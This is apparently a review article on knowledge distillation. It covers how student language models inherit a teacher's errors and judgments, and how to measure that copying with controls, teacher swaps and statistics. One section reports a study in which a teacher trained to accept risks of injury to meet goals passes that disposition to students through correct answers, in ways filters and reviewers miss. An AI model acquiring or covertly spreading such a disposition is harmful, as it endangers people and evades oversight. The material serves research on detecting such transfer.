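The contract company could make the same mistake. Suppose its student has learned from the teacher to give the wrong verdict, "contradicted", a probability of 0.3 whenever a contract doesn't mention something. If the correct verdict, "not mentioned", has a probability of 0.6, a greedy test will never show the problem. The company would have to sample several verdicts for each clause or look at the probabilities directly.

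### Teachers that prefer wrong answers

A planted error is a mistake in what the teacher writes. But in on-policy distillation, even a teacher that can answer correctly may give a high score to a student's wrong answer.

In *Distillation Traps and Guards* (April 2026), Zhan, Jing and colleagues reported that a student's wrong answers often have a lower reverse-KL loss than its correct ones, so training would favour them. They sampled 16 answers from a student for each prompt and compared the loss on those that ended correctly and incorrectly. The wrong answer had the lower loss on 22% to 39% of mathematics prompts and up to 66% of difficult knowledge questions, depending on the models.

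A larger teacher helped only slightly on most tasks. On the hardest knowledge questions, the rate of wrong preferences rose from 60% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher to 66% with a 32-billion-parameter one. However, the loss adds up differences over every token and depends on the probabilities the student assigns. A wrong answer could therefore have a lower loss because it was shorter or because the student gave it a lower probability, rather than because the teacher rated it as more likely.

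In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) looked only at the final-answer tokens in mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter teacher gave a positive signal to 41% of wrong answers and a negative signal to 20% of right answers. Students improved by about the same amount whether they were trained only on examples with these misleading signals, only on examples without them, or on both.

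Misleading scores are therefore weak evidence that a student will inherit a wrong answer. Ding and Zhang got similar gains by replacing the teacher's scores with a fixed penalty on the student's least probable tokens, so their students may have learned little from the teacher's judgment, right or wrong. But they compared accuracy over time and did not check whether students given misleading scores made more of the errors the teacher had rewarded.

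Errors can also pass from student to teacher. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher that was given part of a student's wrong solution and asked to continue it, on problems the teacher could usually solve. As the student's part grew longer, the share of continuations ending in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. The teacher could still identify errors when asked, but it often followed them when continuing.

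Training on such text may strengthen mistakes the student already makes. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) found that on-policy distillation tended to make students worse when it used only problems they were failing. The evidence is mixed, however. Armandpour and colleagues found that the teacher's guidance pointed towards success more often on wrong answers than on right ones, though only weakly in both cases.

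A teacher's agreement with a student's text is therefore poor evidence of where an error came from. Comparing the student's text with answers the teacher writes from scratch gives better evidence.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The planted errors show that a student can acquire a mistake from its teacher and that the training method affects how quickly it does so, but they do not show how many of a teacher's natural mistakes a student will acquire.

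To rule out other explanations, Li and colleagues chose errors that the students almost never made. In earlier experiments, however, untaught controls already made many of their teachers' natural errors, so the starting rates were probably far above the 0.1% to 0.3% at which students trained with reverse KL began to pick up the early ending. Reverse KL may therefore offer little protection against such errors.

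The planted errors were also unrelated to the content of the task. The teacher dropped the last item at random, and each error began with a single token. A natural misjudgment, such as assuming that a contract prohibits whatever it doesn't mention, depends on what the text means and may involve many decisions. It could be harder for a student to learn, or could spread more easily because it affects many answers.

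One exploratory test by Li and colleagues suggests that the delay may not apply to a teacher's natural habits. They used reverse KL to distil a mathematics teacher, with a training budget about 57 times as large as in the main experiments, and tracked phrases that were more common in the teacher's solutions than in the student's. Among 1,248 phrases absent from 1,024 of the student's original solutions, the student closed 97% of the gap to the teacher's rate for the typical phrase. A phrase's initial rarity made almost no difference.

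These were phrases, not mistakes, and most used words already in the student's vocabulary. The student's solutions had also grown to about six times their original length, which gave the phrases more chances to appear. Even so, the result suggests that a behaviour missing from a student before distillation may appear afterwards.

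## Students trained only on a teacher's correct answers

If students learn mistakes from a teacher's wrong answers, a developer could try removing those answers before training. To do this, the developer needs a reference label, or at least a trusted judge, for every item it keeps. The contract company, for example, would have to pay lawyers to check every clause, which is the expense it wanted to avoid.

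### What a correctness filter leaves in

When the teacher gives verdicts without reasoning, filtering out the wrong ones leaves only labels that match the lawyers'. The teacher still influences which clauses remain. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 clauses concern something the contract doesn't mention, and that the teacher is right on 60% of those and 90% of the rest. The filtered set contains 240 "not mentioned" clauses out of 780, so their share falls from 40% to 31%. The "not mentioned" clauses that were removed are the ones on which the teacher mistook silence for prohibition, so the student never sees the lawyers' answers to them. It could therefore develop the same tendency as its teacher, even though every verdict it trained on was correct.

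A student inherits much more from the teacher if it trains on the teacher's written reasoning rather than only its final answers. A filter that checks only the final answer will pass a bad argument that happens to reach the right one. Even a sound argument reflects the teacher's choices of wording and emphasis.

### Two teachers with opposite dispositions

Tang and Yen tested whether correct answers can pass on a disposition, specifically how readily a model accepts a risk to people to meet a goal. They made two teachers by training Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. In one scenario, a change carries a 2% chance of injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat 2% as low enough to proceed.

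The test was ManagerBench, a set of workplace decisions in which a model must choose between its goal and people's safety. For example, faster routes would halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The original Qwen3-32B chose the safer option in 51% of such cases, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56% and the harm-accepting teacher in 25%. All three scored about 74% on MMLU-Pro, so the training had changed the models' disposition without noticeably changing their knowledge.

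The teachers then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions and showed their working. Tang and Yen kept about 6,900 questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly. Each student was therefore trained on the same questions with correct final answers, and only the teacher's text differed. This rules out the selection effect in the contract example.

The table shows how often the students chose the safer option on ManagerBench. The gap is the difference in this rate between the students of the two altered teachers.

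| Student | Before distillation | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.0% | 18.9% | 34.2% | 15.2 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.0% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

The teachers were 31 points apart, so the Qwen2.5 students reproduced most of the difference. However, when Tang and Yen retrained the Qwen2.5 and Granite students with two other random seeds, the gaps were smaller than in the main results, at 19 and 23 points for Qwen2.5 and 19 and 17 for Granite.

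A particular teacher's influence becomes clear only when another teacher takes its place, as in the teacher-swap test with jet classifiers. Learning from the original teacher raised the rate at which Granite chose the safer option by 21 points, while learning from the harm-accepting teacher raised it by only 4. Comparing Granite only with itself before distillation would have been misleading, because the 4-point rise might suggest that the harm-accepting teacher had made it more cautious.

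### Uneven transfer between model families

Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with two versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as teachers. These teachers were 27 points apart, nearly as far as the Qwen teachers, but the gaps between their students were only 13.6 points for Qwen2.5, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. They did not establish why. The slightly smaller difference between the teachers can explain little of it. How closely teacher and student are related doesn't seem to explain it either, because Ministral comes from the same developer as the Mistral teachers and still inherited less than Qwen2.5 did.

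Earlier work gave reason to expect weak transfer between model families. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a typical case: a teacher told to love cats writes number sequences, and a student trained on them can come to favour cats too. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that an animal preference could also pass through faithful paraphrases, even of text that contradicted it, but describes the evidence for transfer between different models as mixed.

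The role of the training method is also disputed. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an argument that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Tang and Yen used LoRA for all their students, so their results don't show whether ordinary fine-tuning would have the same effect.

### The 2% of tokens on which the teachers differ

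To find out what transmitted the disposition, Tang and Yen gave both altered Qwen teachers the text before each token in an answer and compared their most probable next tokens. They call a token a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer would choose it and the other teacher would choose a different one. About 2% of tokens were divergence tokens.

Most of these tokens look harmless. The 40 most common for each teacher include punctuation, formatting and words such as "the" and "with", but nothing about safety. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but never in the other teacher's. A person checking the training data for signs of a dangerous attitude would be unlikely to notice these patterns.

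The researchers then retrained the students without counting those positions in the loss. As a control, they left out an equal number of randomly chosen positions where the teachers agreed.

| Positions left out | Gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Gap, Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

The Granite result is convincing because 9.5 points is well below the gap for any of the three seeds. The Qwen2.5 result is less convincing because one ordinary retraining had already produced a gap of 19 points. A significant gap remained in both students, so the rest of the text must also carry some of the disposition.

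Paraphrasing the answers did not remove the effect. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models rewrite the teachers' answers, and kept only the rewrites that were still correct. For the Granite student, the gap was 22, 15 or 7 points, depending on which model did the rewriting. The rewriting model also influenced the student. Compared with before distillation, the Qwen2.5 student was 15 points less likely to choose the safer option after training on the original Qwen3-32B's answers as rewritten by Ministral, the model least inclined to avoid harm, and 19 points more likely after training on Granite's rewrites of them.

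The gap also appeared when students were not trained on the teacher's text. With on-policy distillation and reverse KL on the same questions, it was smaller, about 7 points for Qwen2.5 and 9 for Granite, but still significant. Reverse KL had kept rare planted errors out of most students in short training runs, but it did not keep out this disposition.

Diluting the data worked better than editing it. Replacing half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's made Qwen2.5 indistinguishable from a student trained only on the original teacher's answers. For Granite, three-quarters of the answers had to be replaced.

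### Low error overlap can miss an inherited judgment

Measuring errors on science questions would probably not have revealed any of this. The two Qwen2.5 students scored 56% and 58% on held-out questions from the subjects they had trained on, and the difference was not significant. Tang and Yen compared accuracy, not individual wrong answers, so these students may also have repeated some of their teachers' scientific errors. But even if they repeated those errors no more often than an untaught control, that would not show how they weigh an injury against a deadline, because the science questions don't test it.

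The contract company could be misled in the same way. Suppose it filters its teacher's answers, tests the student on new clauses and finds that the student repeats no more of the teacher's errors than the control does. The company then lets the student decide which contracts need a lawyer's attention. The student may have inherited the teacher's tolerance for legal risk, which the clause tests did not measure. Low error overlap is evidence only about the task on which it was measured, so the company would need a separate test for each new kind of decision.

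However, Tang and Yen tested whether students inherit a disposition, rather than a factual error. ManagerBench measures how often a model prefers one side of a trade-off, and they had deliberately trained their teachers to take opposite sides. The effect was also fairly specific, since the students showed no consistent difference in how often they complied with harmful requests. The study therefore doesn't show that a student would learn a teacher's false beliefs about contract law from its correct answers. There is better reason to expect a filter to help with factual mistakes, as it did for the OLMo2 student trained on a weak teacher's labels.

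### Identifying a teacher from its student's writing

If correct answers carry traces of the teacher that wrote them, it might be possible to identify a student's teacher without looking at mistakes. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, on text from five possible teachers. The tasks included summarising articles, answering questions and following instructions.

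Plain similarity between the student's text and each teacher's was almost useless for identifying the real teacher. A classifier using it scored about 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one set of science questions, a student of Llama3-8B had a word-overlap score of 0.54 with its real teacher and 0.56 with two others. As with raw agreement, most of the similarity probably comes from the task, since competent answers to the same question share many words.

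Sentence structure was more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for common sequences of four, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb. A simple classifier based on these patterns identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing. Short word sequences did nearly as well on some datasets and slightly better on the instructions.

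Another obvious approach is to ask which teacher's text the student finds most probable. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that this picked the right teacher for only two of 19 students, partly because some teachers write text that any model finds easy to predict. They got all 19 right by subtracting a baseline:

score = average log-probability under the student − average log-probability under an earlier version of the student

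The earlier version serves much the same purpose as an untaught control. In one test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

The method relies heavily on the teacher's reasoning. For seven public models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it identified the right teacher every time when given R1's full text and never when given only R1's final answers. A student trained only on contract verdicts would provide even less to analyze, so its mistakes would remain the best evidence of which teacher it was trained on.

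An outside investigator may not have an earlier version of the student to use as a baseline. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) returned to parts of speech but took their baseline from the other candidate teachers. A candidate counts as unusually close to the student only if it is closer than the candidates typically are to one another. The method correctly identified R1 as the teacher of 12 public models. Developers had distilled these models from R1 and then trained them further, ten of them without any more R1 text. Because all 12 had the same teacher, a method biased towards R1 would have given the same results. However, this method also correctly ruled out R1 as the teacher of the two original models that developers had used to make the 12.

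These methods can establish who taught a student, but a student may write like its teacher without sharing its errors.

### Tracing individual sentences

In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) looked for the teacher's influence in answers written by distilled reasoning models. They calculated how probable each sentence was under the distilled model, its teacher and the original student. They defined a sentence's probability as the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so that long sentences would not score low just for their length.

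They sorted the sentences into four types. With typical thresholds, the rules are roughly as follows.

| Type | Rule | Example: teacher, original student, distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | All three probabilities within 0.10 | 0.80, 0.78, 0.85 |
| Teacher | Teacher's probability higher than the original student's by more than 0.10 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.65 |
| Student | Original student's probability higher than the teacher's by more than 0.10 | 0.25, 0.55, 0.60 |
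| Boosted | Teacher and original student similar, distilled model different | 0.40, 0.38, 0.75 |

On new mathematics and science questions, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text on average. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start of an answer, where the models analysed the question and planned.

In the two smaller models, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers, while boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones. Distillation may therefore strengthen habits that the student already had, including bad ones. An error can become more frequent after distillation even if the teacher doesn't make it, as also seemed to happen with the looping translation models. But this is only a correlation, and easy questions could produce both more correct answers and more teacher sentences.

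The labels are also weaker evidence of a sentence's origin than their names suggest. A "teacher" sentence is one to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the original student did, and another strong model might do the same. To check this, Liu and colleagues substituted gpt-oss-120b for the real teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The share of teacher sentences fell to the lowest of the four types, so the label does depend on the particular teacher. They didn't apply the method to the sentences where an answer first goes wrong, which would be a more direct way to look for inherited mistakes.

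## Reading shared errors when the teacher is mostly right

A student trained only on contract verdicts produces no written reasoning, so the company has to look for inherited judgment in its mistakes. A more accurate teacher makes this harder. Suppose the company switches to a teacher that is right on 95% of clauses, which is above the 90% limit that Klein and colleagues recommend for measuring error consistency. A test on 1,000 clauses will contain only about 50 teacher errors, and the company can learn about copying only from those.

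### How many teacher errors a test needs

Assume that the student repeats 75% of the teacher's errors in the long run and an untaught control repeats 60%. If s and c are these two repeat rates and n is the number of teacher errors in the test, the standard error of the difference is

√( s(1 − s)/n + c(1 − c)/n )

With n = 50, the standard error is about 9.2 percentage points, so the difference of 15 points is only about 1.6 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −3 to 33 points. Statistical significance usually requires 1.96 standard errors. The company would have a 37% chance of reaching that threshold, even though its student really does repeat more errors than the control.

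Quadrupling the number of teacher errors to 200 would halve the standard error. The same difference would then be 3.2 standard errors, and the chance of detecting it would rise to about 90%. The number of random clauses lawyers must judge to find 200 errors depends on the teacher.

| Teacher's accuracy | Random clauses needed for 200 teacher errors |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 2,000 |
| 95% | 4,000 |
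| 99% | 20,000 |

Detecting smaller differences takes far more teacher errors. The Transformer jet student repeated 67% of its teacher's false positives when trained without distillation and 75% when trained with it. To detect a difference of that size equally reliably, the company would need about 670 teacher errors, or 13,400 clauses.

Sampling several verdicts per clause can reveal tendencies that greedy testing hides, but it doesn't add any teacher errors. The arithmetic also assumes the clauses are independent, which is optimistic because the ContractNLI test set has 17 claims for each contract, and a teacher that misreads one definition may get several of them wrong. The company should therefore resample whole contracts when it calculates an interval.

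### Comparing the models clause by clause

The student and control answer the same clauses, so the company can use a paired test instead of the formula above, which assumes they answer different ones. Suppose the student repeats 38 of the 50 teacher errors and the control repeats 30, as follows.

| | Control repeats the error | Control does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student repeats the error | 28 | 10 | 38 |
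| Student does not | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The two models behave alike on 38 clauses, which therefore give no evidence about which model copies more. Of the other 12, only the student repeats the error on ten, and only the control does on two. If both models were equally likely to repeat the teacher's errors, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, and the result is significant even with only 50 teacher errors.

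Pairing helps more when the two models are more similar. If the student had repeated 15 errors that the control avoided, and the control had repeated 7 that the student avoided, the totals would still be 38 and 30. But a 15-to-7 split is much less surprising, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

A significant result shows only that these two trained models differ. Some of the difference may come from the random order of the training examples, since Goel and colleagues found that retraining on a different half of the data changed about 11% of a model's predictions. The company should train several students and several controls, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their jet taggers, before it attributes the difference to the teacher.

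### Choosing clauses the teacher probably got wrong

Lawyers' time is the main expense, so the company would like to spend it on clauses where the teacher is likely to be wrong. It could choose those on which the teacher had low confidence. Choosing test items this way is called *active testing*. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), a second model guides the choice, and a small number of labels is enough to accurately estimate the average loss of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

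Suppose the company has 20,000 clauses and flags the 2,000 on which the teacher was least confident. The teacher is wrong on 600 of the flagged clauses and 400 of the others, so it is 13.5 times as likely to be wrong on a flagged clause.

But the flagged errors may not be typical. If they are mostly hard clauses, the control might repeat 70% of them and the student 80%. On the errors the teacher made confidently, the rates might be 45% and 67.5%. Across all 1,000 errors, these rates average to the original 60% and 75%. A company that tested only flagged clauses would find a difference of 10 points instead of 15.

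To remove this bias, the company can draw clauses from both groups and weight each one by the inverse of its probability of selection. Survey statisticians have used this method since the 1950s, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) cites it as a way to get unbiased estimates from unequal sampling. If lawyers judge 500 flagged clauses and 1,500 others, each error in a flagged clause counts four times and each error in the others counts 12 times.

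| How the company uses 2,000 lawyers' verdicts | Teacher errors found | Expected difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clauses | 100 | 15 points | 2.3 |
| 500 flagged and 1,500 others, weighted | 183 | 15 points | 2.7 |
| Flagged clauses only | 600 | 10 points | 4.0 |

The weighted sample is only slightly better than a random one, because its estimate depends heavily on the 33 or so errors from the larger group. Testing only flagged clauses is the best way to detect whether the student copies at all, but it gives a poor estimate of how much the student copies.

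The company must choose the clauses without using the student's or control's answers. If it picked clauses on which the teacher and control disagreed, the control's repeat rate would automatically be zero, and almost any student would look like a copy. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) acknowledges a milder version of this problem in a benchmark for classifying speakers from text. The benchmark oversamples texts on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels, and the same model was then evaluated on it.

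Swapping the teacher avoids most of the expense, because that test uses only clauses where two teachers disagree, and the company can find those without a lawyer. If both teachers are right on 95% of clauses and share 60% of their errors, they will disagree on about 160 clauses in 4,000. Lawyers would have to judge only those 160 to find the 80 errors that each teacher makes alone. However, the test cannot detect inheritance of errors that both teachers make.

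### Faulty reference labels

Some of a good teacher's apparent errors are errors in the reference labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that, on one image benchmark, 42% to 48% of the errors recorded for the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled.

Suppose the teacher is truly wrong on 50 of 1,000 clauses, and the reference labels are wrong on 30 others, where the teacher is right. The company's records will show 80 teacher errors. A student that has learned the lawyers' standard perfectly gives the right verdict on all 80 clauses. On 30 of them, that verdict matches the teacher's and contradicts the reference label. The student therefore appears to repeat 37.5% of the teacher's errors without making any mistakes. Its error consistency with the teacher is 0.52, and its same-wrong-answer rate is 100%.

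Comparing the student with a control doesn't solve the problem, because the control also gets many of these clauses right. If the student repeats 75% of the teacher's real errors and the control repeats 60%, and both are right on 95% of the 30 mislabelled clauses, their recorded repeat rates will be about 82% and 73%. The faulty labels reduce the difference from 15 points to about 9.

Faulty labels can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose both models repeat 60% of the teacher's real errors, but the student is right on 95% of the mislabelled clauses and the control on 80%. The student's rate of repeating the teacher's errors will appear about 6 points higher than the control's, only because the student is more accurate.

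The problem gets worse as accuracy rises, as it does with faulty answer keys in comparisons of unrelated models. If the teacher were right on 99% of clauses, the same 30 labels would account for three-quarters of the recorded errors.

Some widely used reference labels are much worse than this. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. The benchmark's reference labels were based on facts extracted by GPT-4. The researchers estimate that at least 27% of the test labels are wrong or belong to questions with no computable answer, and that the original labels understate the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points.

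### Judging the clauses afresh

The company should ask lawyers to judge the disputed clauses again without seeing the teacher's verdict or the reference label. A lawyer who sees the teacher's verdict may accept it too readily, which would remove some of the teacher's real errors from the count.

Image labelling provides direct evidence of this tendency. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that showing annotators a proposed label made them more likely to choose it on some datasets, but had little or no effect on a set of driving images. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions from a language model also influenced crowdworkers labelling ambiguous text. It leaves open whether experts would be influenced less, so the company has no good reason to assume that its lawyers would not be influenced.

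Review is not always blind. For *Decoding Complications*, a study of stroke records, a neurology resident labelled 1,000 entries while seeing GPT-5.2's labels, and a senior doctor then checked them with model labels visible. Nobody independently labelled the entries a second time. The researchers call the result a development set because they used it both to compare models and to refine their prompt.

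If lawyers recheck only the clauses on which the teacher and the reference label disagree, they never review clauses that both get wrong in the same way, even if the model's answers are hidden from them. Rechecking can therefore only remove errors from the teacher's record. Medical researchers call this selective rechecking discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, describes it as biased and typically not recommended.

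The lawyers could judge the 80 disputed clauses mixed with a random sample of 200 from the 920 undisputed ones. If they rejected the shared verdict on two of the 200, the company could estimate that the teacher had made about nine more errors among the 920. Mixing the clauses also prevents the lawyers from assuming that something is wrong with each one.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to review sentences that an AI-written hospital summary might have wrongly left out. They did not mix in control sentences that the summary covered or that were clearly unimportant, so they could not estimate how often the clinicians confirmed an omission that wasn't real.

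The teacher should not help write the reference labels either, since its own errors would then count as correct answers. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) kept its teacher's labels out of the test set for this reason. Simulations in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) suggest that labels written by a language model can seriously distort the measured accuracy of a diagnostic model. Those simulations assumed the two models made independent errors. But a student of the labelling model would probably score higher than it should, because the labels would mark its inherited errors as correct.

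### When experts disagree

Fresh judgments do not always settle what the right answer is, even when two experts agree that a model is wrong. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians label the same 300 sentences according to whether a doctor's summary reflected their content. The clinicians agreed on 81%. On 58 sentences they agreed with each other but not with GPT-5-mini. A third annotator judged those 58 blind and agreed with the model on 26.

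Who settles disputes between annotators can also affect the results. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical text, compared three sets of reference labels. The first kept only the passages on which all the original annotators agreed. The other two added disputed passages, settled by medical experts in one set and by fact checkers in the other. The original annotators' measured precision varied notably between the three.

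The contract company could reasonably have three lawyers judge each reviewed clause independently, then calculate the repeat rates in two ways. The strict version counts a teacher error only when all three lawyers reject the teacher's verdict, and the looser version counts one when at least two do. If one lawyer agrees with the teacher, the clause may be open to legitimate interpretation, and a student that gives the same verdict has not clearly inherited a mistake. But discarding all such clauses would leave only the easier ones, where copying may be less common.

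The company can then check whether the result depends on a particular lawyer. Three experts in *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faulty image labels, often disagreed about which labels were wrong. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers often require at least 0.667. The paper repeated its analysis leaving out one expert at a time, and also resampled the experts along with the images. If the difference between the contract student and its control remains when the company runs the same checks, the lawyers' disagreements are unlikely to explain it.

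### When the teacher lacks something the expert knows

Because all this reviewing is expensive, the company might be tempted to monitor only how closely the student matches its teacher. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) prove in a simplified setting that this can hide a serious failure.

They study an expert, a teacher and a student, each a network with one hidden layer that outputs a single number. The expert's hidden units respond to three underlying factors. The teacher has the same design but lacks the third factor, and the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. In the contract example, the third factor might be an industry custom that lawyers take into account but that is missing from the teacher.

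Let e, t and s be the outputs of the expert, teacher and student. Hara and Hino define two errors:

distillation error = ½ · average of (t − s)²

true error = ½ · average of (e − s)²

Each training step depends on t − s, and neither output contains the missing factor. The student therefore trains the same way and ends up with the same distillation error however strong the factor is, but the true error rises steadily as the factor becomes stronger.

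To see where the extra error comes from, write e − s as (e − t) + (t − s) and square it. Subtracting the distillation error from the true error then gives

gap = ½ · average of (e − t)² + average of (e − t)(t − s)

The first term is the teacher's own error. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the second term is zero and the student has exactly the teacher's error. An imperfect student can do better if its output differs from the teacher's in the direction of the expert's. Suppose that on one input the expert's output is 1.0, the teacher's 0.6 and the student's 0.7. The teacher's error is 0.08 and the second term is −0.04, so the gap is 0.04. Adding the distillation error of 0.005 gives the student a true error of 0.045, which is lower than the teacher's.

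In numerical experiments, the gap reached about 0.27 when the expert had 12 hidden units and the missing factor was at the strongest setting tested. Making the student larger improved its fit to the teacher but hardly changed the gap. Hara and Hino recommend improving the teacher in such cases. A company that saw only the distillation error could not detect this problem.

The central result follows almost directly from the setup, because a student cannot respond to something that never affects its training. Hara and Hino's student also starts with no knowledge of the industry custom, whereas a pretrained student may already know about it, as strong students of weak teachers apparently knew many things their teachers did not.

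To keep the equations manageable, their analysis assumes that the student learns none of the quirks of the teacher's individual hidden units. The results therefore concern knowledge that the teacher lacks, and cannot show how many of the teacher's particular mistakes a student would copy.

### Students scored against experts' judgments

A few studies have trained students on labels made by models and then scored the students against experts. Ye and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled of these experiments, on medical risk scores. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 cases with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its answer matches the label. One copy learned from the original MedCalc-Bench labels, and the other from labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro had recalculated from the patients' notes, with access to web search and a calculator.

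Three physicians then calculated the scores for 50 test cases themselves, in most cases without seeing either label.

| Agreement with the physicians on 50 cases | Original labels | Recalculated labels |
|---|---|---|
| The labels themselves | 20% | 74% |
| Student before training | 28% | 28% |
| Student after training | 38.4% | 51.9% |

This is a form of teacher swap, since the students differed only in the source of their labels. The student given worse labels was 13.5 points less accurate. But it was wrong on about 62% of these cases, while the original labels were wrong on 80%, so it repeated at most about three-quarters of the wrong labels and cannot have fully adopted the errors of the process that produced them. Ye and colleagues did not report how many it repeated.

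The 13.5-point difference overstates the typical effect because the researchers chose the cases on which the two sets of labels disagreed most. Across 887 test cases, the difference was 8.7 points. That figure may favour the student trained on recalculated labels, because the researchers scored both students against labels made the same way as that student's training labels.

The published 95% interval for the 13.5-point difference, 10.6 to 16.6, also seems too narrow for a test of 50 cases. If the two students' answers were independent, the standard error from the choice of cases alone would be about 10 points. The 887 cases make it unlikely that the difference is due to chance, but its size when measured against physicians' judgments is much less certain.

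*Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction* (Vedula, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares models that mark diseases and medications in medical text. For each category, the researchers trained one copy of BioBERT, a small language model, on labels from larger models and another copy on labels from human experts. The second copy serves as a control because it had no teacher model. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of true mentions a model finds with the share of its marks that are correct.

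| F1 against human annotations | Diseases | Medications |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Student trained on teacher's labels | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Control trained on human labels | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Both students slightly outperformed their teachers but fell short of the controls. The disease results look like partial inheritance. According to the annotations, about 21% of the words the teacher marked as diseases were wrong, compared with 22% for the student and 13% for the control. The student evidently learned to mark too many words as diseases, although the researchers did not check whether it marked the same wrong words as the teacher.

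The human annotations were unreliable. Two medical students reviewed a sample of the best models' apparent errors. Where a model had marked something that the annotators had not, they judged the model right in 63% of cases for medications, 73% for diseases and 82% for symptoms. The reviewers could see both the model's label and the reference, so these figures may be too high. Even if the true figures were half as large, many of the errors that a student model seemed to share with its teacher would be correct answers. The control's advantage may also come partly from learning the annotators' habits, including their omissions.

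Lin and colleagues give a small example of how teacher-made labels can favour a student. They trained a model on GPT-5-mini's labels to predict which sentences from a patient's notes a doctor would include in a summary. They compared it with GPT-5-mini itself, which made the same prediction without seeing the summary. They scored both on the probability of ranking a sentence that belongs in the summary above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

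| Reference labels | Student | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini's labels | 0.842 | 0.819 |
| Clinicians' majority labels | 0.820 | 0.857 |

The student is ahead on the labels it learned to imitate but behind on the clinicians' labels. Neither difference is statistically significant, since the 300 sentences came from only 15 hospital admissions. The order also did not reverse when the researchers counted only sentences whose content the summary stated directly. The example is a reason for caution about teacher-made labels, but it doesn't prove that they misled anyone.

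*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of text annotation, comes closer to isolating the effect of a teacher's mistakes, although it relies on the datasets' own labels rather than fresh expert judgments. The researchers trained small models to sort questions by the kind of answer they need, such as a person or a place. The teacher, a large model, labeled 72% to 81% of test questions correctly, depending on the prompt. A student trained in the ordinary way on the teacher's labels was 81% accurate, compared with 97.8% for a model trained on the dataset's labels.

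The small model could clearly learn the task, so most of the student's errors must have come from its labels. When Xia and colleagues had the teacher output every plausible answer instead of only one, the student's accuracy rose to 87.8%. Labels that include the teacher's uncertainty can evidently help a student avoid some errors.

None of these studies reports how often the student and a control gave the teacher's exact wrong answer. Together they show that model-made labels can make a student less accurate by experts' standards, but not how much of that loss consists of the student repeating the teacher's errors.

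### What different results support

Along with the repeat rate and the teacher swap, the company can measure its own student's accuracy on the clauses that the teacher got wrong. Comparing this accuracy with the control's shows whether the repeated errors replaced right answers or other wrong ones.

Error consistency is a poorer guide to copying than the repeat rate, because it has a ceiling and can rise with little extra copying, as it did for the Transformer jet student. A larger rise in agreement on the teacher's errors than on its right answers is also weak evidence of copying, since agreement on the right answers has less room to rise.

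The table assumes that lawyers judged the clauses blind and that the test is large enough to distinguish the rates. With only 50 teacher errors, a result of "same" may just mean the test was too small.

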